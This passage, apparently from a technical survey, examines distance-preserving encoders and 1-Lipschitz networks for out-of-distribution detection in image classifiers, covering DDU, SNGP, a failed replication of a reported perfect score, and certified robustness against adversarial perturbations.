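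Larger coefficients are used partly because they can improve accuracy. In *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021), Smith, Huang and colleagues got 94.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a coefficient of 0.9 and 95.8% with 3. Cao and Zhang add that the usual quick estimate of a convolution's largest singular value is much too high, so dividing by it constrains the layer more tightly than the coefficient suggests. The true Lipschitz constant could therefore be below 1 in some layers, but this is not guaranteed.

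### How much a density can still change

A bound on distances also limits how far an encoder can distort a density. Suppose the encoder is invertible and keeps all $d$ dimensions. The singular values of its Jacobian lie between $K_L$ and $K_U$, so the volume term in the change-of-variables formula lies between $d\ln K_L$ and $d\ln K_U$. When we compare two inputs, the difference between their log-densities in feature space can therefore deviate from the difference in input space by at most

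$$d\,\ln\frac{K_U}{K_L}.$$

With $d = 512$ and a ratio of 1.1, the limit is about 49 nats, a factor of $10^{21}$ in density. An encoder that distorts distances by no more than a tenth can therefore reverse the ranking of two inputs whose densities differ by many orders of magnitude, because a small distortion can occur in all 512 dimensions at once. For ten residual blocks with $c = 0.5$, the limit is about 5,600 nats. Keeping the ratio at 1.1 over ten blocks would require $c$ of about 0.005.

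These are worst cases, which arise only if the encoder stretches every direction at one input and shrinks every direction at the other. But a tighter bound is not clearly better. If $K_U = K_L$, the encoder can only rotate, reflect, shift and rescale its input. The density over its features would then rank images exactly as the density over pixels does, and flows trained on CIFAR-10 pixels assign higher density to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Cao and Zhang concede that too strict a constraint harms detection, because Euclidean distance between pixels is a naive measure of how different two images are. The encoder has to distort pixel distances to be useful, but the theory does not determine by how much.

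### Why fewer dimensions always cost something

The bounds for residual blocks assume that the output has as many dimensions as the input, but an image encoder's output has far fewer. The wide ResNet in most of these experiments turns 3,072 pixel values into 640 features, and Smith and colleagues prove that no map to fewer dimensions can be bi-Lipschitz.

The simplest case is a continuous map from the plane to a line. As a point moves around a circle in the plane, the map's value at that point minus its value at the opposite point changes continuously. After half a circle, the two points have swapped places, so the difference has changed sign. It must have been zero somewhere on the way, which means the map gives two opposite points the same value.

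The Borsuk-Ulam theorem extends this argument to any number of dimensions. It implies that every continuous encoder from 3,072 pixel values to 640 features gives some image other than uniform mid-grey exactly the same features as its photographic negative. That image may look like static, so the theorem does not show that collapse affects photographs.

Smith and colleagues also describe how to find collapsed pairs. With 3,072 inputs and 640 outputs, every image has at least 2,432 independent directions in which a small step of length $\varepsilon$ changes the features by only about $\varepsilon^2$. Many such steps therefore lead to a distant image with almost the same features. Using a version of this search that needs less compute, they moved CIFAR-10 images a distance of 4.47 while the features moved only 0.89 with a coefficient of 0.9, and 0.71 with a coefficient of 6. The tighter constraint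 helped a little, but did not prevent the search from working.

Photographs probably occupy a small, lower-dimensional part of pixel space, and an encoder could keep all of them apart without contradicting the theorem. Smith and colleagues look for such a weaker guarantee in the way a ResNet shrinks images. It usually uses convolutions that skip every second position, which is equivalent to an ordinary convolution followed by discarding pixels. Discarding pixels preserves gradual changes in brightness but destroys fine detail. For example, a row that alternates between white and black becomes indistinguishable from an all-white row if only the white pixels remain.

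They prove that a residual block with $c < 1$ preserves at least a fraction $1-c$ of the distance between the coarse, low-frequency versions of two images. The proof requires the difference between the images to be mostly coarse, both in the pixels and in every intermediate layer. Many CIFAR-10 images and feature maps don't meet this requirement, but the conclusion still held. The branch $g$ reduced coarse distances, as the proof needs, in every residual block and for every pair of CIFAR-10 images tested.

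This was also true of networks trained without spectral normalization, so the constraint does not explain it for CIFAR-10. The constraint made more difference on MNIST, where the first block violated the condition for 31% to 45% of inputs when the coefficient was 3 or more, or when there was no normalization. All these checks compared images from the same dataset, but a detector depends on the distances between ID and OOD images, which might behave differently.

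### DUQ and SNGP

Two methods from 2020 combined a constrained encoder with an output layer whose output depends on distance. DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), by van Amersfoort and colleagues, learns a centre for each class in the representation space. Its score decays exponentially with the distance to the nearest centre. It constrains the encoder with the gradient penalty.

SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process), by Liu and colleagues, uses spectral normalization and replaces the classifier's last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. Like DUQ, it changes how the classifier is trained. DUQ was also hard to scale. Postels and colleagues could not get it to converge on CIFAR-100, because the centres became very noisy with a hundred classes and few images of each.

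### Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

Mukhoti and colleagues asked whether these special output layers were necessary once the encoder was well behaved. Their method, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), trains an ordinary classifier with a constrained encoder and fits the density afterwards:

1. Train a ResNet with the usual classification loss, and apply spectral normalization throughout training.
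2. Run the training images through it and record the feature vector $z$ that the last convolutional layer gives each image.
3. For each class $y$, compute the mean $\mu_y$ and covariance $\Sigma_y$ of its feature vectors, and the share $\pi_y$ of training images in the class.
4. Score a new image by the density of its features under the mixture of these Gaussians,

$$q(z) = \sum_y \pi_y\,\mathcal{N}(z;\,\mu_y, \Sigma_y).$$

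5. Flag the image if the density is below a threshold chosen from the training images. Otherwise, use the softmax to predict its class.

The fit takes one pass through the training data and needs no OOD images, but each class must have more training images than there are features. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so with 640 features each class's covariance matrix has no inverse, and the density is undefined unless one adds a small constant to the diagonal or regularizes the matrix in some other way.

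Mukhoti and colleagues also made two small changes to the ResNet. A standard ResNet's shortcut connection uses only one pixel from each block of four when it halves the resolution. They averaged all four instead, so that a change in any of them reaches the next layer. They also replaced ReLU with leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero.

DDU keeps the softmax because ambiguity and unfamiliarity are different problems. A handwritten digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 is ambiguous but familiar, so a classifier should be unsure of its class without calling it OOD. Mukhoti and colleagues added many such digits to MNIST and used images of clothing as OOD data. Softmax entropy, which is high when the probabilities are spread over several classes, separated digits from clothing with an AUROC of only 83.0% because it was also high for ambiguous digits.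 The same network's feature density reached 99.9%.

The table gives AUROC for wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over 25 runs.

| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 94.44% | 89.39% | 88.42% |
| DUQ | 93.71% | 85.92% | 86.83% |
| SNGP | 94.0% | 91.13% | 89.97% |
| DDU | 97.86% | 91.34% | 91.07% |
| Ensemble of five networks, entropy | 97.73% | 92.13% | 90.06% |

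DDU roughly matches the ensemble using one network instead of five. Its lead over SNGP is less certain, because baseline results evidently depend on who trained the models. Cao and Zhang, using the same architecture, report 97.8% for SNGP on SVHN and 91.6% on CIFAR-100, which would put SNGP level with DDU.

Harder data leave much more room for improvement. ImageNet-O, for example, contains images of unknown classes that were selected because they fool ImageNet classifiers. With ResNet-50, DDU reached 59.4% on it, compared with 50.7% for softmax entropy and 55.5% for the best score from an ensemble of three.

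### Whether the constraint does the work

Crediting the constraint with DDU's success requires evidence that the same density does worse without it. The table compares wide ResNets trained with and without spectral normalization. Smith and colleagues use a coefficient of 3 for the constrained network.

| Experiment | ID / OOD | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mukhoti and colleagues | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 96.08% | 97.86% |
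| Mukhoti and colleagues | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 90.94% | 91.34% |
| Mukhoti and colleagues | CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 87.54% | 87.53% |
| Mukhoti and colleagues | CIFAR-100 / Tiny ImageNet | 78.13% | 83.13% |
| Smith and colleagues | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 95.64% | 94.07% |
| Smith and colleagues | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 90.16% | 89.74% |

In the experiments of Mukhoti and colleagues, the constraint helps clearly on two dataset pairs, slightly on a third and not at all on the fourth. On CIFAR-100 against SVHN, softmax entropy reached 77.42%, and the whole improvement over it comes from switching to a density. In the experiments of Smith and colleagues, the unconstrained network has the higher average on both pairs, though the differences are within the variation between runs.

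The results of Smith and colleagues count more strongly against the theory at coefficients below 1, where the per-block guarantee applies. With a coefficient of 0.9, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 was 86.9%, more than three points below that of the network without normalization. If detection worked because the feature map preserved distances, this network should have done best.

Mukhoti and colleagues concede that normalization made little difference on CIFAR-10 and suggest that residual connections matter more. Their evidence is VGG-16, which lacks these connections and whose feature density reached 89.3% on SVHN without normalization and 89.6% with it. Normalization alone clearly does little for VGG-16, as one would expect, since it limits how far the network can stretch distances but not how far it can shrink them. But VGG-16 is also a less accurate classifier than a wide ResNet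 and differs from it in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of residual connections.

A 2023 comparison by Charpentier and colleagues tested ResNet18 encoders with no constraint, with residual connections alone, and with both residual connections and a Lipschitz constraint. The residual connections provided most of the protection against collapse. Using both improved detection on simple datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, but not significantly on CIFAR-100 or on Camelyon, a set of microscope images of lymph-node tissue.

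Postels and colleagues varied the strength of the constraint in several methods trained on MNIST, and rotated the test digits by up to 180 degrees. With a stronger penalty, DUQ's uncertainty estimates were worse at identifying wrong predictions. Only a method that trains the encoder so that the input can be reconstructed improved clearly with more regularization. They suspect that the distance-based methods do not benefit because Euclidean distance between images has so little meaning. Charpentier and colleagues found that features can collapse even with reconstruction, so it is not a reliable remedy either.

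### Using a layer before the collapse

If the last layers of a classifier merge inputs that earlier layers kept apart, one could fit the density to the features of an earlier layer. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (Jimenez and Katzfuss, 2025) does this with pretrained classifiers.

To choose a layer, they compute how much of the variation in its features lies within classes,

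$$\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_W)}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_T)},$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance around the class means and $\Sigma_T$ the covariance around the overall mean. The ratio is zero when all images of a class have the same features. They treat a layer as collapsed if it is below 0.2. For example, two equally common classes centred on −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, have a ratio of $0.25/1.25 = 0.2$, exactly at the cutoff. Among the uncollapsed layers, they take the one where assigning each image to the nearest class mean gives the highest accuracy. They then compress its features and fit one Gaussian per class.

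In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, spectral normalization delayed this kind of collapse until the final layer. Without it, collapse began earlier, but some layers before that point already classified images about as accurately as the final layer. So the normalization changes the features, but an earlier layer of an ordinary network can provide a similar representation.

Jimenez and Katzfuss repeated the test on MNIST with added ambiguous digits. ResNet-18 detected clothing with an AUROC of 99% with normalization, without it, and when an intermediate layer was used. Mukhoti and colleagues had used this test to argue for a regularized encoder, but they had compared a normalized ResNet-18 with different architectures, LeNet and VGG-16. Using an intermediate layer of VGG-16 raised its AUROC from 93% to 100%, because the network lost the information that distinguishes clothing from digits only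 in its last layers.

Digits are easy to distinguish from clothing, so this is limited evidence for harder cases. The selection rule also uses only ID images, so it can favour a layer that preserves variation within known classes but discards the property that would reveal an unknown class. Using too early a layer, however, brings in the edges and colours that make a density over pixels unreliable for OOD detection.

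### A perfect score that did not replicate

The strongest claim for the constraint comes from Cao and Zhang's Deep Hybrid Model. It passes the features of a spectrally normalized ResNet to both a linear classifier and a normalizing flow, and trains all three together. In 2022, they reported an AUROC of 100% for CIFAR-10 against both SVHN and CIFAR-100, for CIFAR-100 against both SVHN and CIFAR-10, and for a dataset of requests to a virtual assistant.

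They argue that a bi-Lipschitz encoder approximately preserves volume, so the density of the features is close to the density of the images. They consider the bi-Lipschitz constraint the main improvement over OpenHybrid, which also trains a flow and a classifier on shared features but doesn't constrain the encoder. Without spectral normalization, their model averaged 99.8% on SVHN and 95.1% on CIFAR-100, which matches OpenHybrid's published figures. Individual runs ranged from below 90% to 100%.

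The explanation has two weaknesses. The bounds on volume require a coefficient below 1, but Cao and Zhang used 6 for images. Also, if the feature density equaled the density of the images, images of house numbers should get high density, as they do with flows on pixels. A good result would then have to come from the classifier changing the density rather than preserving it.

In the master's thesis *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Hybrid Models*, Schlumbom (2024) tried to reproduce Cao and Zhang's results. They had not released their code, so Schlumbom built the model from the paper and tested many settings. The best version, trained on CIFAR-10, reached 97.4% on SVHN and 90.6% on CIFAR-100, slightly below DDU.

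A detail missing from the paper could in principle explain the gap. Some details mattered a great deal. For example, one optional rescaling of the features lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-100 to 75.4%. But an AUROC of 100% on CIFAR-100 means that the method rates essentially all 10,000 ordinary test images as more familiar than any of the 10,000 unfamiliar ones, and no other method here comes close to that. Without a successful replication, these figures are poor evidence for the constraint.

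When Schlumbom trained the encoder together with a flow, spectral normalization seemed to have no effect above a coefficient of about 4, and training without it was no less stable. Below 2, both classification accuracy and detection declined sharply. The standard deviation of the features was 0.204 with a coefficient of 3, but 0.042 with 0.95. Schlumbom concludes that the encoder was raising the density by shrinking its features, the problem with joint training described earlier. In 640 dimensions, shrinking every feature by this factor of about 4.9 adds about 1,000 nats to the log-density.

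The constraint was meant to prevent collapse but thus coincided with more of it. This doesn't contradict the theory, which guarantees only that, with a coefficient of 0.95, each block preserves at least 5% of the distance between its inputs. Over a dozen blocks, the guaranteed fraction falls to about $2 \times 10^{-16}$. Schlumbom suggests choosing the smallest coefficient that does not reduce the spread of the features on ID test images. Measuring this spread requires no OOD data, and it tracked detection performance better than classification accuracy did.

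Schlumbom also tested the model on photographs of stink bugs, using four species established in New Zealand as ID data and two foreign species, one of them a feared agricultural pest, as OOD data. The species look very similar, and the model performed worse than on the standard benchmarks. A few different markings on a shell make only a small difference in pixel distance, so an encoder that preserves pixel distances won't necessarily separate the species clearly.

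### Changes in appearance, and driving scenes

Preserving distances can reduce accuracy when an object's appearance changes but its class does not. Charpentier and colleagues trained encoders on ordinary MNIST digits and tested them on coloured ones. The bi-Lipschitz constraint made the classifier less accurate on the coloured digits. They attribute this to the encoder being forced to represent colour, which is irrelevant to reading a digit. An unconstrained encoder can ignore colour, which is a useful form of collapse.

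Such changes are common in driving, since a road at dusk or in the rain still contains the same kinds of object. Postels and colleagues tested networks that assign a class to every pixel of a street scene. In one test, they added blur, noise and similar corruptions to Cityscapes photographs. In another, they trained networks on midday scenes from the driving simulator CARLA, then lowered the sun in steps to below the horizon and increased the rain. They measured how well each score separates wrong predictions from correct ones, which is a different task from detecting OOD inputs. The table gives the AUROC for this task, with results on corrupted CIFAR-10 images for comparison.

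| Score | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted Cityscapes | CARLA, dusk and rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 78.2% | 81.5% | 85.4% |
| Ensemble | 85.0% | 83.5% | 86.3% |
| SNGP | 83.3% | 83.3% | 85.3% |
| DDU's feature density | 67.3% | 73.1% | 46.7% |

DDU's density does worse than softmax entropy on all three and falls below chance in the simulator. SNGP, which has a similar constraint on its encoder but takes its uncertainty from its predictions, beats softmax entropy on the first two and ties with it on the third. The constraint is therefore unlikely to be the main problem. The density depends only on how unusual the features are, and a pixel of road at dusk can have unusual features even when the network labels it correctly.

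The comparison is somewhat unfair to DDU, which uses the density to decide whether to trust the softmax and then relies on the softmax for ambiguous inputs. But a car that used this density to decide when to hand over control would do so because the lighting had changed, and the density would be no better than chance at identifying the pixels the network got wrong.

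## The view that a guaranteed distance should replace density

Even with a distance-preserving encoder, a small change to an image can raise the density of its features by a large factor. An attacker may therefore need only an imperceptible change to get a flagged image accepted. Some researchers replace the density with a distance computed by a 1-Lipschitz network, so that a change of Euclidean size 0.2 to the image changes the score by at most 0.2.

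### Building a 1-Lipschitz network

Spectral normalization sets a layer's largest singular value to 1 and lets the others be smaller. If ten layers in a row halve distances in the same direction, inputs that differ only in that direction end up about a thousand times closer together. The network is still 1-Lipschitz, but its output barely responds to those differences.

Orthogonal weight matrices avoid this because all their singular values equal 1. Such a matrix satisfies $W^\top W = I$. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give the short proof that it preserves every distance:

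$$\|W(x-y)\|^2 = (x-y)^\top W^\top W (x-y) = \|x-y\|^2.$$

An ordinary training step makes the matrix slightly non-orthogonal. One remedy is the Björck method, which repeatedly replaces $W$ with $W\big(I + \tfrac12(I - W^\top W)\big)$. Each round turns a singular value $\sigma$ into $1.5\sigma - 0.5\sigma^3$, so a value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.975 and then 0.999. The network performs these rounds as part of its computation, so training can adjust an unconstrained matrix while the layer always uses the nearly orthogonal version.

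The activation function must not shrink distances much either. ReLU erases the differences between negative values. GroupSort, the sorting activation that Glazunov and Zarras used in their VAE, turns the pair $(-1, 3)$ into $(3, -1)$. Since it only reorders values, it preserves distances locally and never increases them.

With GroupSort, a 1-Lipschitz network can compute the absolute value of a number, which ReLU cannot do while keeping a slope of 1. The first layer maps $x$ to $(x, -x)/\sqrt2$, GroupSort turns this into $(|x|, -|x|)/\sqrt2$, and the last layer subtracts the second entry from the first and divides by $\sqrt2$, which gives $|x|$. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on such networks by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), reports a proof that GroupSort networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. They caution that the proof measures distance by the largest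 change in any coordinate and does not immediately carry over to Euclidean distance. A 2025 result shows that ReLU is enough if the network also has residual connections.

The guaranteed distance depends on the gradient norm, which is the slope of the score in its steepest direction. In a 1-Lipschitz network, this slope is at most 1. Suppose it is only 0.1 everywhere and the score is zero at the edge of the ID region. An input 5 units outside that edge then scores −0.5, which guarantees only that changes smaller than 0.5 will leave it outside. With a slope of 1, the score would be −5 and the guaranteed distance would equal the true distance. Square orthogonal layers and GroupSort make a slope of 1 possible because they keep the gradient's length unchanged as it passes back through the network.

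A penalty on slopes other than 1 is an alternative that needs less computation, but Coiffier and Béthune (2024) point out in *1-Lipschitz Neural Distance Fields* that training never fully minimises the penalty. The slope can still exceed 1 in places, and the network then overestimates the distance. A network that is 1-Lipschitz by construction cannot overestimate the distance, even before training is finished.

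### Learning the distance to the edge of the data

In 2023, Béthune, Novello and colleagues turned such a network into a detector in *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*. Their method, One Class Signed Distance Function learning, estimates how far an input lies from the edge of the data's support, the region where ID inputs can occur. Writing $\mathcal{X}$ for the support and $\partial\mathcal{X}$ for its edge, the signed distance is

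$$S(x) = \begin{cases} \;\;\,d(x, \partial\mathcal{X}) & \text{if } x \text{ is in } \mathcal{X},\\ -d(x, \partial\mathcal{X}) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This function is itself 1-Lipschitz, so a 1-Lipschitz network is a natural way to represent it. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) includes a proof in two cases. If $x$ and $y$ are on the same side of the edge, one can travel from $x$ to $y$ and then to the edge point nearest $y$, so $x$ is at most $\|x-y\|$ farther from the edge than $y$ is. If they are on opposite sides, the straight line between them crosses the edge, so their distances to the edge add up to at most $\|x-y\|$.

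Nobody knows the true distances for a set of photographs, so the network cannot learn them from examples. Béthune and colleagues train it to separate ID inputs, labelled $y = 1$, from artificial negative samples, labelled $y = -1$. The loss for each input is the hinge Kantorovich-Rubinstein loss,

$$\lambda \max\big(0,\, m - y f(x)\big) - y f(x).$$

The first term penalises inputs whose scores are on the wrong side of zero or within a margin $m$ of it. The second rewards high scores for ID inputs and low scores for negatives, with no upper limit on the reward. An unconstrained network could increase this reward indefinitely by scaling up its outputs, but a 1-Lipschitz network's scores for two inputs can differ by at most the distance between them. It therefore does best with a slope of 1 throughout, which the signed distance has.

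The theorem behind the method assumes that the support is bounded and that the negative samples cover everything in a surrounding box except a gap of width $2m$ around the support. The best 1-Lipschitz function then equals the signed distance $S(x)$ plus $m$ on both the ID data and the negatives. For example, suppose ID inputs fill the interval from −1 to 1 evenly and negatives fill the rest of the interval from −5 to 5, with $m = 0.1$ and a gap of 0.2 on each side. If the negatives are evenly divided between the two sides, the best function is $1.1 - |x|$. It is 1.1 at $x = 0$, where the signed distance is 1, and −1.9 at $x = 3$, where the signed distance is −2.

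The theorem allows any positive $\lambda$, but some values are too small. In the same example, suppose only one negative sample in a thousand lies to the left of the data. With $\lambda = 100$, the straight line $1.1 - x$ has a total loss of −2.66, slightly better than the −2.60 of the correct function, even though it scores every input on the left as familiar. With $\lambda = 1{,}000$, the line does much worse than the correct function. The negatives therefore need to cover the region around the data, and $\lambda$ has to be large enough that errors matter even where negatives are sparse. Béthune and colleagues used values from 100 to 1,000.

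#### Moving random points towards the data

Covering the surroundings is hard for images, because a random point in pixel space is static. A network trained only against static could place the edge almost anywhere between static and photographs. Béthune and colleagues therefore use the partly trained network to generate harder negatives:

1. Draw a random point $z$ from the box, and a random number $\eta$ between 0 and 1.
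2. Compute the score $f(z)$ and its gradient.
3. Move the point towards the level $-m$, just outside the estimated edge, by the step
$$z \leftarrow z - \frac{\eta}{T}\,\frac{f(z)+m}{\|\nabla f(z)\|^2}\,\nabla f(z).$$
4. Clip the point to the box, and repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been $T$ steps.
5. Train the network for a few steps with the resulting points as negatives, then start again.

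This adapts the Newton-Raphson method, which follows a function's slope to find where it reaches a given value. If $f(z) = -2$, $m = 0.1$ and the slope is 1, the point is 1.9 away from the target level. With $\eta = 1$ and $T = 4$, each step covers a quarter of the remaining distance, which leaves it 0.6 away after four steps. Smaller values of $\eta$ leave points farther out, so the negatives are spread along the paths towards the data.

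Some negatives may land on the support, and the network then gets contradictory labels there. Béthune and colleagues assume that real ID samples greatly outnumber such points, which is reasonable for images. To save time, they update the network only a little between rounds, which they concede loses some of the theoretical guarantees. Coiffier and Béthune found the Newton-Raphson steps unnecessary for shapes in two or three dimensions, because uniformly sampled points already cover the surrounding space.

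### Why this score is not a density

The signed distance measures how far an input is from the edge of the support and does not depend on how probability is spread inside it. In the earlier example with density $2x$ between 0 and 1, the density is higher at $x = 0.9$ than at $x = 0.3$, but the signed distances are 0.1 and 0.3, so the two scores rank these points in opposite orders. Likewise, an ID cluster that holds one in a million inputs gets the same scores as a cluster of the same size and shape that holds half of all inputs.

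This can help OOD detection, because a rare ID input is still an ID input. But the signed distance works poorly when ID and OOD inputs overlap, because their relative frequencies then matter and can't be determined from the support.

The distinction between the inside and outside of the support is less clear in practice than in the definition. If photographs lie on thin surfaces in pixel space, almost every ID image is on the edge of the support, and the score is essentially minus the distance to the nearest possible ID image. Béthune and colleagues describe their method as a version of nearest-neighbour search that stores the distances in a network instead of searching the training set.

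### The certificate and certified AUROC

For a 1-Lipschitz score $f$ and any change $\delta$ to the input,

$$f(x) - \|\delta\| \;\le\; f(x+\delta) \;\le\; f(x) + \|\delta\|.$$

Because the network is 1-Lipschitz, an OOD input that scores −0.5 cannot rise above −0.3 under a change of Euclidean size 0.2. If the detector flags everything below zero, an attacker needs a change of at least 0.5 to get this input past it. Computing this guarantee takes one pass through the network, and it holds whatever method the attacker uses. Strongly anomalous inputs are also harder to disguise than borderline ones, because they score further below zero.

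The certificate extends to a whole test set. In the worst case, an attacker with a budget of $\varepsilon$ lowers every ID score by $\varepsilon$ and raises every OOD score by $\varepsilon$. An ID input is then certain to keep a higher score than an OOD input only if it started more than $2\varepsilon$ ahead. Certified AUROC is the share of ID-OOD pairs with such a lead,

$$\text{AUROC}_\varepsilon = P\big(f(x_{\text{in}}) - f(x_{\text{out}}) > 2\varepsilon\big).$$

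Suppose the ID scores are Gaussian with mean 0.5, the OOD scores are Gaussian with mean −0.5, and both have a standard deviation of 0.2. The AUROC is almost 100% without an attack, 98% certified at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, and 50% at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. For larger budgets it falls below 50%, since an attacker might be able to reverse most of the ranking. (The formula that Béthune and colleagues print has the sign of the $2\varepsilon$ shift reversed, though their reported values decrease with $\varepsilon$ as they should.)

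### Results on tables and images

Béthune and colleagues first tested the method on 19 tabular datasets from medicine, network security and other fields. The training data included unlabelled anomalies. Among 15 methods, the signed distance had an average rank of 7.1, slightly ahead of a one-class support vector machine (7.5) and nearest-neighbour distance (7.8). Isolation forest, which measures how few random splits separate a point from the rest, was best at 4.5. The signed distance did well on some datasets, such as recordings of spoken vowels (AUROC of 94.7%, against 73.9% for isolation forest), and badly on others, such as a set of web connections (67.5% against 99.96%). Its average rank is somewhat too favourable, because Béthune and colleagues reported the best result from four margins for each dataset.

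On images, they trained on one class of MNIST or CIFAR-10 at a time and treated the other nine as OOD. The table gives the average AUROC without an attack.

| Data | Signed distance | DeepSVDD | One-class SVM | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.5% | 94.8% | 91.3% | 92.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.4% | 64.8% | 64.8% | 55.4% |

DeepSVDD trains an ordinary network to map ID inputs close to a single centre and scores each input by its distance from that centre. Both methods therefore use a distance as the score, but DeepSVDD's network has no limit on how much it can stretch the distances between inputs, which makes it a useful comparison under attack. The next table gives the certified AUROC of the signed distance, and the AUROC of both methods under projected gradient descent, a standard attack that alters the images by following the gradient in small steps.

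| Size of change | MNIST, signed distance, certified | MNIST, signed distance, attacked | MNIST, DeepSVDD, attacked | CIFAR-10, signed distance, certified | CIFAR-10, signed distance, attacked | CIFAR-10, DeepSVDD, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 93.2% | 93.2% | 90.2% | 53.1% | 59.0% | 54.4% |
| 0.06 | 89.9% | 92.8% | 89.7% | 48.8% | 58.2% | 46.5% |
| 0.14 | 78.4% | 91.8% | 88.2% | 38.4% | 56.7% | 28.4% |
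| 0.28 | 57.5% | 89.8% | 84.5% | 22.5% | 53.9% | 9.2% |
| 1.00 | not reported | 68.2% | 61.9% | not reported | 39.8% | 0.1% |

The attacked figures for the signed distance come from a single run, while the certified figures are averages over several, which is why some attacked values on CIFAR-10 exceed the clean average of 57.4%. The signed distance is still much more robust than DeepSVDD. A change of 0.28, little more than one grey level per colour value in a CIFAR-10 image, destroys DeepSVDD's ranking but barely affects the signed distance.

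The practical value of this robustness depends on how well the detector works on clean images. The detector performs well on MNIST and near chance on CIFAR-10, with or without perturbations, and its certified AUROC on CIFAR-10 is below 50% for all but the smallest perturbation. Choosing the best margin for each class raises the clean CIFAR-10 average only to 62.1%, and Béthune and colleagues did not count this result because choosing the margin requires OOD images. Performance also varies widely between classes, which the averages don't show. At a perturbation size of 0.28, certified AUROC is 96.2% for a detector trained on the digit 1 and 14.1% for one trained on the digit 2.

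The certified figures are far below the attacked ones. If the network had a slope of exactly 1 everywhere, an attack on both ID and OOD images could follow the gradient and come close to the certified value. The gap suggests the slope is often less than 1. Béthune and colleagues note that a slope of 1 is easy to enforce in fully connected layers but remains a research problem for convolutions.

### Distance to a class centre, and why a log-density is different

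Any 1-Lipschitz encoder $\phi$ gives the same guarantee for the distance to the nearest class centre, $\min_k \|\phi(x) - c_k\|$, so the certificate does not require the signed distance. By the triangle inequality, changing the input by $\delta$ changes the distance to each centre by at most $\|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi(x)\| \le \|\delta\|$, so the smallest distance also changes by at most $\|\delta\|$. If an input's features are 5 units from the nearest centre, they are still at least 4.8 units from every centre after the input changes by 0.2.

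The guarantee requires the encoder's Lipschitz constant to be 1, or at least known. The ten residual blocks discussed earlier, with a coefficient of 0.5, can stretch distances by a factor of 58, so a change of 0.2 to the image could move the features by 11.5. The guarantee also does not prevent feature collapse.

A Gaussian log-density has no such constant, even when the encoder is 1-Lipschitz. Take a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction and an input whose features are a distance $r$ from the mean. Moving the features towards the mean by $\delta < r$ raises the log-density by

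$$\frac{r\delta - \tfrac12\delta^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

With $\sigma = 1$ and $\delta = 0.2$, the increase is 0.18 at a distance of 1 and 19.98 at a distance of 100, and no single bound holds for all inputs. One can still compute a bound for each input. For this simple Gaussian, a threshold on the density is equivalent to a threshold on the distance, so the distance's certificate also applies to the density threshold.

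The more serious problem arises when the features have unequal spreads, as they do in Deep Deterministic Uncertainty. The Mahalanobis distance divides the deviation from the mean along each principal direction by the standard deviation in that direction, so its Lipschitz constant is one over the smallest standard deviation. If the smallest standard deviation is 0.01, changing the features by 0.2 can change the Mahalanobis distance by 20, which is close to the typical distance of about 23 for an ID input in 512 dimensions. Directions with a small standard deviation make the density sensitive to unusual inputs, but they also make it easy to manipulate.

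### Other certified detectors

Certified detection is possible without a 1-Lipschitz network. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, train an ordinary classifier to have low confidence on a large collection of unrelated photographs and on every version of them in which each pixel value changes by at most $\varepsilon$. They work out the range of values that each unit in the network can take under these changes. For instance, if a unit computes $2a - 3b + 1$, with $a$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3, its value lies between 0.9 and 1.9. Repeating this layer by layer, a technique called interval bound propagation, gives an upper limit on the classifier's confidence. Training lowers this limit for the unrelated photographs.

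The table gives the AUROC on unaltered images, the AUROC under the strongest attacks tried, and the AUROC guaranteed by the intervals. Only the OOD images are altered here, whereas Béthune and colleagues also allow changes to the in-distribution images. Outlier exposure trains on the same unrelated photographs but doesn't use the intervals.

| ID / OOD | Training | Clean | Attacked | Guaranteed |
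|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN / CIFAR-10, $\varepsilon = 0.03$ | Ordinary | 95.2% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10, $\varepsilon = 0.03$ | Outlier exposure | 100.0% | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10, $\varepsilon = 0.03$ | Intervals | 99.7% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | Ordinary | 84.3% | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | Outlier exposure | 92.4% | 11.0% | 0.0% |
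| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | Intervals, easiest 80% of photographs | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | Intervals, all photographs | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |

The guarantee is nearly perfect for house numbers, which look nothing like the photographs used in training. For CIFAR-10, some of the supposedly unrelated photographs show CIFAR-10 classes, so forcing low confidence on all of them also lowers confidence on in-distribution images. Applying the intervals only to the easiest 80% of these photographs recovers most of the clean performance but loses part of the guarantee.

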